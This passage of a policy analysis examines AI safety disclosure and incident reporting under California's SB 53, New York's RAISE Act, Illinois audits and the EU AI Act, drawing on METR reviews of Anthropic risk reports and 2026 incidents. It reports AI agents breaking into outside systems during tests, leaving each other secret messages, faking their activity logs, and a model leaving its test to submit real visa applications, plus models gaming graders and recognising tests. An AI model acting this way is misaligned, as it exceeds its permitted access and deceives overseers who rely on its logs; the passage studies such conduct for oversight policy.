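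This is an audit of compliance, which sounds narrower than an audit of safety, since a developer could pass by perfectly following a weak framework. But the same section of the act bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a serious auditor would have to check whether the developer's claims about danger fit its evidence. How closely audits examine those claims will depend largely on how the first auditors read that clause. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in model reports to be machine-readable, which should make developers easier to compare.

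A voluntary accord with the White House may bring in auditors sooner. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that, to implement the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what standards apply.

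Congress has yet to legislate. The main bill before it is the Frontier Act, and Anthropic has circulated an alternative draft, which leaked in October 2026. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence and would override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, but thought it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. A federal law that overrides state laws could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

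### Scoring the documents

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks published by 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company set a numerical limit on how much risk it would accept, or specified a capability that would make it pause development.

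A company that adopted all the best practices in the 12 frameworks would still score only 52%. Each company could therefore improve by copying the others, but more than half of every company's shortfall is material that none of the frameworks contains. This may partly be because nobody knows how to write it. An aircraft maker can set a limit on an engine's failure rate because it has records of many engines failing. A developer that published a precise yearly probability of losing control of a model would score better on such a rubric, but it might have made the number up.

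The best evidence of change over time is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than capabilities and safeguards. It scored companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about their training data, computing power, models and users. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, including xAI, so the fall exaggerates how much any one company had stopped disclosing. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that developers were becoming more open before the law required it.

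Both scores measure what a company writes down, so a careful developer whose framework has little detail would score lower than a less careful one with a well-written policy. Judging a company's conduct requires knowing whether it did what it promised, and there is little public evidence on that.

The best-known allegation of a broken promise concerns OpenAI. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused the company of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards against misbehavior by such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

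The dispute was over one passage in a framework that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. If the framework had been vaguer, there would have been nothing to dispute. A prosecutor who wants to encourage specific frameworks might do better to start with companies whose promises are too vague to break, but SB 53 makes those cases much harder to bring.

Developers sometimes reveal their own lapses. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through several that Anthropic disclosed in a document published in August 2026. The company had often graded models in training partly on their written-out reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader and make that reasoning less useful for spotting bad intentions. It had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. In one instance, it had run unmonitored agents with access to sensitive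 resources. None of these is necessarily a breach of the framework, and SB 53 doesn't obviously require a developer to publish any of them. Ranking developers by the number of lapses they admit would penalise Anthropic for its frankness.

### METR reads Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's risk reports go further than the state laws require, and METR, an outside non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of them. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of that report and published its own assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

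By August 2026, Anthropic's risk reporting had grown to 186 pages. Its *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop many kinds of harm. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Models might recognise tests more often than it believes, or their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they get larger.

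Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

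METR and Anthropic therefore agree that the risk is low but disagree about much of what supports that conclusion, and the disagreement matters a great deal for the next model. Suppose a catastrophe needs three things: the model is misaligned (10% likely), it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe (1%), and the safeguards fail (50%). Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5%. If the original risk had been low because the safeguards were excellent, a more capable model would have been less alarming. A reader who knows only that the risk is "low" can't tell which situation the company is in.

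The review's most useful finding for disclosure law is that redaction can leave even a careful reader too optimistic about a company's safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues had Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is one report by one company, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples. Still, evidence of this kind is rare. Researchers who study Item 1C can measure how specific a statement is, but they cannot compare it with the draft that the lawyers cut. The closest cyber case is AT&T, whose real reason for classifying its data theft as material came out only when SEC staff wrote to ask. METR could report which conclusion the withheld examples supported without publishing them, which researchers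 cannot learn by analyzing the published text.

### What happened when outsiders looked elsewhere

Two weeks later, METR reviewed the August report's treatment of a different danger, that AI might greatly speed up AI research. It had much better access this time, because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

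When a company sets, measures and interprets its own threshold, the threshold is useful only if the company is willing to admit that a model has reached it. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. It may have had sound technical reasons, and SB 53 would require a developer to publish a justification for a material change. An outside reviewer can judge that justification better than the public can, because the reviewer can see the test results above and below the threshold.

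Reviews can also change the text. When METR (2026) assessed a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it reviewed a version from 11 February and then a revised one from 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to update the public document to match the revision. Its March review found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though some places needed more analysis. METR's May review of another report also had an original and an updated version. Some of the benefit of a review is therefore not visible in the final document, because some faults have already been fixed.

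Preparing documents for METR exposed a gap in Anthropic's own checks before METR had read anything. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts to send to METR, it came across a batch that its search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious. In the interviews about Item 1C, practitioners described a similar benefit from having to write down who oversees cyber risk, but they had no example as concrete as this one.

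### How independent the reader is

In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues call their work "relatively lightweight" and state that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR made only minor changes and did not alter its conclusions.

A company's veto over the publication of reviews matters even if the company never uses it. If developers could commission ten reviews and suppress the four harshest, the remaining six would give a flattering picture even if they were accurate. The October review seems inconsistent with that worry, because it is harsh and Anthropic allowed its publication. But Anthropic has a reputation for caution to protect, and another developer might choose differently.

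For the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement that, except where it notes otherwise, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. Legislators could require this kind of statement with little extra work. SB 53 requires developers to describe their own redactions, but a developer is the wrong party to judge whether its redactions are misleading.

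Critics want evaluators to be more independent of AI companies than a contract allows. Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

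The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look better than it is, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But the October review suggests that social ties haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public. METR's lack of authority looks like the more serious problem, because it can call a report inadequate but can't make the company write a better one or delay a model.

Illinois law solves part of this problem. The developer can't skip the audit or veto the report, and the auditor has to disclose conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as listed companies do with their accountants, and the ban on financial interests doesn't cover friendships or shared offices.

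### Why a capability is harder to disclose than an incident

A data breach report describes something that has already happened, while a capability disclosure describes what a model could do if someone tried, and the result depends on how hard the tester tried. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a difficult hacking task on each attempt. A developer that allows one attempt per test will see the model fail 95% of the time, while one that allows 20 independent attempts will see at least one success about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Both developers can report their results accurately, but the second test is closer to real misuse because a criminal can also try repeatedly.

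SB 53 requires developers to disclose the results of whatever assessments their own frameworks call for, so a company that tests lightly has less to disclose. Outsiders can't tell whether such a company is ignorant or hiding something, which is the same problem Dye's argument raises for cyber risk. Unlike a computer network, a model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

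Unlike facts about a breach, a capability report can go out of date. It describes one model with one set of safeguards, and the developer may be working on the model's successor by the time anyone has checked the report. METR's October review appeared 14 weeks after the mid-July date that the report's risk assessment covers, which is not slow by auditing standards. A yearly audit could describe models that customers no longer use. This is a reason for auditors to concentrate on how a company tests its models and makes decisions, since those practices last longer than any single result.

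Detailed disclosures can also do harm. If a developer explains exactly which steps of making a pathogen its model can help with, it tells a would-be attacker which model to use and which steps are likely to be difficult. The SEC faced a similar problem when it dropped a requirement for technical details from its cyber rule, but the risk there was milder because a hacked company can usually fix the weakness before describing it. Knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after it is published.

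### What developers withhold, and the replies

The permitted grounds for redaction fairly summarize developers' reasons for withholding information. Public safety is the strongest reason for withholding test content, since few people want a company to publish working instructions for a weapon. But it doesn't justify keeping everything about a test secret. Without revealing any laboratory steps, a developer can say how many experts tested a model, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and whether the model passed the threshold. Those facts would let readers judge how thoroughly the company had tested the model.

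Trade secrets are a more contested reason for withholding details. A developer that publishes its method for monitoring models gives rivals something it paid to develop. Cotra replies that helping rivals is much of the reason to publish, because every developer's models need to be safe and companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private. She reports that researchers at AI companies already read each other's model reports for ideas about training and monitoring, but that the reports rarely include enough detail to be as helpful as they could be. Her case is most persuasive for safety methods that don't also make a model more capable. That distinction isn't always clear, since a method for making a model follow instructions reliably is also commercially valuable.

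Cotra also doubts that auditors can do much with what companies now publish, because she considers their safety claims too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. If she is right, the state laws' bans on misleading statements will be hard to enforce, since a prosecutor can't prove that "low risk" was false when nobody has defined "low". The laws also exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, which protects honest mistakes but gives developers another reason to keep their claims general.

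Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish their evidence along with the verdict, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge whether an investigator was competent or merely friendly. The METR case partly supports her. Readers learned a lot from the reasons behind the verdict that risk was low, and would have learned little from the verdict alone. But Anthropic had held back the evidence that changed METR's mind about monitoring, so a rule that relied only on publication would have missed it. Even Cotra accepts some limits on what is published, since she cites as a good example an investigation for which METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

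## AI incidents: what gets reported, and to whom

Incidents should be easier to disclose than capabilities because they have already happened, but lawmakers have to decide which incidents count. The US states chose a narrow definition. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A California official told legislators that the state's law hadn't required OpenAI to report its case.

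### What the laws count as an incident

The California Legislature requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
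- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, uses the same definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Illinois law does too.

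Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt. A publicly traded developer would probably have to tell investors much sooner, because Item 1.05 covers material thefts of a company's data.

Both states have a 24-hour deadline for emergencies, but it doesn't close this gap. It applies only when an event that already counts as a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The stolen weights wouldn't qualify even if the developer expected an attack the next day. Most developers would presumably call the police anyway, but these laws don't require it.

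The EU's definition is broader. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to at least one death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for doing so. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, even if no one is injured.

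| Rule | Who reports | Normal deadline | Shorter deadlines | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, police or another suitable authority |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | New office in the state's financial regulator; in an emergency, police or another suitable authority |
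| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers | 15 days under the code of practice | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, not yet in force | Companies that supply the system | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
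| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, not yet in force | Deployers | Immediately | None | The supplier first, then the importer or distributor and the national authority |

New York's reporting deadline is harder to delay than the SEC's, which starts running only once a company decides that an incident is material. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so putting off the determination doesn't extend the deadline. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the law doesn't specify how certain the developer must be.

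Early reports can be very short. Both states ask for the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but don't have to. Since a developer could fill in the form in an afternoon, the narrow definition of an incident is harder to defend.

### Deployers

A hospital that only uses a frontier model has no incidents to report under the American state laws. The EU AI Act's rules will cover the hospital if the system's purpose is on the Act's high-risk list. For example, if a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients to see first, and the system contributes to a patient's death, the hospital will have to immediately tell the supplier and then the national authority.

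Telling the supplier first makes sense because the supplier may be able to stop the same fault at a hundred other hospitals. But the supplier also has the most to lose from publicity, so the hospital has good reason to notify the authority itself. The hospital can report an AI incident only if it suspects the AI. A nurse who sees a patient wait too long may blame a busy night, and the hospital may never check how the system ranked that patient.

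California has a separate law for companion chatbots, signed in October 2025. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will be an unusual source of data on users' wellbeing, but they will count referrals rather than deaths or injuries. A company that detects distress well could report more referrals than one whose chatbot misses it.

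### Reports that the public can't read

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. New York's reports are confidential too.

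In California and New York, the public gets a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents. California's first is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. New York's office must also recommend any changes it thinks the law needs. The EU's AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives.

A state could receive even less information if Congress creates federal reporting requirements. California and New York both let a developer comply by following a federal reporting rule that the state has approved as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of each report. California's law doesn't mention copies, so the state's office might have to get the information from the federal government.

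No official count of reported incidents exists yet. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a register of the yearly report, shows no filing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers won't be able to tell from an anonymised total whether nothing serious happened, the definition excluded what did happen, or developers failed to report.

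### Databases built from news stories

Until official figures appear, anyone counting AI incidents has to rely on public databases. The best known are the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project whose editors review public submissions, and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both depend mainly on press reports.

The OECD's entries on Anthropic illustrate the problems. The monitor's software generated one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), from an article about the company's July announcement. It also generated a second, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September. Both describe the same break-ins at three organisations. A researcher counting entries would record two break-ins instead of three and date one to September, although all three took place between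 April and July. Such errors are easy to fix by hand for a famous case but much harder to fix across thousands of obscure ones.

Press coverage also distorts the mix of incidents in the database. Suppose AI causes 900 wrongful benefit refusals and 100 chatbot scandals in a year. If journalists report 1% of the refusals and 40% of the scandals, the database will contain nine refusals and 40 scandals. Chatbot scandals will then make up 82% of the entries but only 10% of the incidents. If journalists reported twice the share of each the next year, the number of entries would double even if AI failed no more often.

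A database is still useful for learning how AI can fail, because one well-documented case proves that a kind of failure is possible. But it is a poor source for comparing companies. The Anthropic entries exist because Anthropic searched its records and published what it found. A developer that never looked would have no such entries, just as a listed company that never detected an intrusion would have none to disclose.

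### What OpenAI knew and when

Hugging Face, the victim of the OpenAI incident, was the first to make it public. On 16 July 2026 the company, which runs a website where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. According to KQED, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agent ran on OpenAI's models, one of them an internal prototype.

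Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If a law had required a report within 15 days of detection, the state would have heard by mid-June at the latest, about five weeks before the public did. The activity in May preceded the attack on Hugging Face, so an early report would have looked much less alarming, but it might still have prompted someone to ask whether the tests should continue.

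OpenAI's post, with its updates of 28 and 29 July, lists many of those the company told, including Hugging Face, the owners of other online accounts that the models had used, the maker of a flawed software product, two AI safety research groups (METR and Redwood Research), and the security company CrowdStrike. It doesn't mention a regulator, though OpenAI may have told one in confidence.

Details came out slowly. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack, and that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more information. The date is the first item on both states' incident forms, but the public wouldn't have seen those forms. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, alongside the outside reviewers' findings, but some facts remained undisclosed, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports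 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI set limits on the outside review. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had responded. Their report could therefore be accurate about the models without settling whether the company should have stopped the tests sooner.

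The disclosures were also incomplete. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website.

### Anthropic's search

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, halted its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

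The six days from discovery to publication would have comfortably met California's 15-day deadline if the law had applied. But the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and another that Anthropic found in August dated from January, so the company had gone months without noticing them. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed either. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does nothing to shorten the delay before discovery, and gives a developer no reason to search old records.

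The sequence is good evidence for making at least some incident reports public. Anthropic looked because OpenAI had published, and Meta disclosed a similar case within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A confidential report to California would not have reached either company unless an official had decided to warn them. Anthropic also wrote to the organisations whose systems its models had entered. This may be the most useful disclosure for those organisations, since they could then change their passwords and repair their systems. SB 53 doesn't require developers to notify victims.

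Like OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't mention a regulator among those it told.

### Why California's law didn't apply

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could have applied.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the incident met that clause. The models might have been deceiving OpenAI, or might just have used every available means to complete their task. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident had to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

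More evidence of deception came 16 days after the hearing, when METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. Whether the condition about catastrophic risk was met would still be open to argument, but Snow answered before the public had the most important facts.

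Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or how dangerous it is, yet whether the law requires a report depends on those same facts. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That is a fair aim, since reports of stolen laptops could overwhelm a state office. But a law could exclude those and still cover a model that breaks into another company, whether or not anyone can prove it was deceptive. OpenAI itself has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

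### How governments responded

The European Commission first relied on documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office judged those documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared on 14 October, about twelve weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

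*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a dispute over whether the AI Act applies. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment but ended up on real companies' servers doesn't fit neatly into either category. The exemption is also weaker for any model that was already on the market.

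Both companies have signed the code of practice. If the exemption doesn't apply, the code would have required a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cyber breach. Counting from 24 July, Anthropic's deadline would have been 29 July, a day before it told the public. No public record shows whether Anthropic sent the AI Office a confidential report by then.

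By 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). He then sued, arguing that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The lawsuit could reveal what METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages about what its staff knew in May.

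### What families found out in court

Lawsuits have already revealed harm to chatbot users that no disclosure rule covered. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose customers talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. Her complaint quoted his conversations with a chatbot that had kept up a romantic role-play with him and discussed suicide. Until then, only the company and the family could have known what they contained.

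In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm content. If this is true, the company's software repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. That is more important than the fact that a vulnerable teenager used a chatbot, which the public could have guessed.

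Neither death would have been a critical safety incident under SB 53, even if the law had been in force, because the chatbots were not out of their developers' control in the law's sense and each case involved a single death. The EU's definition could cover such a death if a systemic-risk model indirectly led to it, but that link is hard to establish, and the report would be confidential.

Lawsuits are an unreliable substitute for a reporting rule. A family has to find the messages, suspect that they mattered and hire a lawyer. The complaint presents the evidence the plaintiff chose, which the company may dispute, and many cases settle before a trial can test it. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. Court documents can describe one person's experience in detail, but they can't show how many other users had similar conversations.

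### Which events would investors have heard about?

OpenAI, Character.AI and, until November 2026, Anthropic were private companies, so none had to file a Form 8-K about these events. Which of the events would a listed company have had to treat as material?

The table gives a likely answer for each event. It applies California's definition to the Character.AI case as if the law had existed at the time.

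| Event | Material to the AI company's investors? | Reportable in California? | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably | No, according to a state official | Hugging Face announced the attack and OpenAI identified its models |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | Arguable | Apparently not | Anthropic published an account |
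| Agents linked to OpenAI hijack a German website | Probably not on its own | Apparently not | Reuters |
| A teenager dies after conversations on Character.AI | Probably not before the lawsuit | No | His mother sued |

The OpenAI case would probably be material, mainly because the developer had lost track of its own agents for weeks. Customers might leave, and governments might restrict its next model. Investors would care less about the likely fines. Suppose a listed developer is worth $500 billion and has $20 billion in annual sales. The maximum EU fine of 3% of sales would be $600 million, so even a 50% chance of paying it is an expected cost of $300 million, or 0.06% of the company's value. As with AT&T's stolen call records, the case for disclosure would depend on reputation and scale.

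Anthropic's incidents are closer to the threshold for disclosure to investors. The most serious one exposed login details and several hundred rows of another organisation's data. Fixing this would cost a large developer almost nothing, but a company that markets itself as unusually careful might still decide that investors would want to know.

A test based on what matters to investors works worst for the Character.AI case. One user's death would hardly change the expected profits of a service with millions of customers, so a company could honestly judge it immaterial. The legal costs and publicity could make it material once the family sued, but by then investors could learn about it from the public complaint without a company filing.

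## Which cyber lessons carry over to AI disclosure rules

US officials considered borrowing from cybersecurity before any state had a frontier AI law. NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024), a chapter in a report by the US telecommunications policy agency, describes three views among people who sent the agency comments. Some thought cyber practice was a poor model for AI, some thought it already covered AI, and others wanted to extend it. NTIA mostly agreed with the last group and recommended making some accountability measures compulsory, depending on the risk. But the SEC's cyber rule was only three months old, so NTIA had almost no evidence of how the rule worked.

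### What the two settings have in common

Investors can't inspect a company's network and the public can't inspect an unreleased model, so both depend on what the company chooses to describe. Some readers may also misuse the details. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out that many kinds of risk management deal with accidents or the weather, while cybersecurity and AI both must account for people trying to cause harm. In both fields, a frank disclosure can also be used in a lawsuit, so lawyers tend to prefer vague wording.

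Companies also take time to understand what happened, and both hacked companies and AI developers face the temptation to wait until they do before disclosing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government after discovering that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first.

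### What is different about AI

A hacked company bears much of the harm itself, but most victims of a biological attack planned with an AI model would own no shares in the model's developer. Findings about investors from cyber disclosure are therefore a poor guide to AI rules. State breach notification laws are a closer match because they protect people outside the company. AI Frontiers recommends learning from environmental risk management about harm to outsiders, which is consistent with the success of the Toxic Release Inventory.

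Thousands of companies file Item 1C statements, but only a few train the most capable AI models, so one agency could read every frontier developer's reports closely. But researchers couldn't run a reliable difference-in-differences study on half a dozen companies, and readers might guess which developer an anonymised summary describes.

Many more companies could be involved in AI incidents, though. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. It adds that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. A rule that covers only frontier developers would miss most of these tools.

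A dangerous capability also exists before anyone uses it. Merken and Scarcella (2026) note in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a developer may have no clear duty to publish alarming behaviour it finds in testing if there is no breach, consumer harm or effect on investors. The closest cyber equivalent is a software flaw that nobody has exploited yet, which the studies of breach laws and SEC filings don't cover.

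Finally, a securities rule would not cover every developer, because some are private. It would now apply to Anthropic but not to OpenAI, while the state laws and the EU's AI Act apply to both.

### The trigger

Legislators can let companies judge which incidents matter, list harmful outcomes, or list events that count whether or not they harm anyone.

The SEC's materiality test relies on companies' judgement. After an SEC official asked companies to reserve Item 1.05 for material incidents, they moved many of their reports to Item 8.01. According to ComplianceHub.wiki, companies never found most of the incidents they first reported voluntarily to be material. The evidence that companies changed how they classified incidents in response to the request is fairly good, since the shift followed a dated statement, although the numbers are small. The shift doesn't show that companies were dishonest,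 because the SEC had asked for it. With AI, however, a company could honestly judge an incident immaterial because it hurt only people outside the company.

A list of reportable outcomes leaves less to judgement, but it can exclude almost every incident. California, New York and Illinois mostly require an incident to involve deaths, injuries or enormous damage, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly qualified.

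The list has to be precise, whatever it contains. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries. They report that when US road safety regulators were unclear about which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that there were defects or that the problems affected safety. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulators had identified.

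Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model theft and loss of control even if no one has been harmed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, would add near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

A 2026 case shows what these proposals would cover. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes how Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The harm was negligible, but a regulator would want to know that a model had left its test because a page didn't load. The law would also have to specify whether this was one incident or 20. *Open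 Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count repeated failures as an unsolved question.

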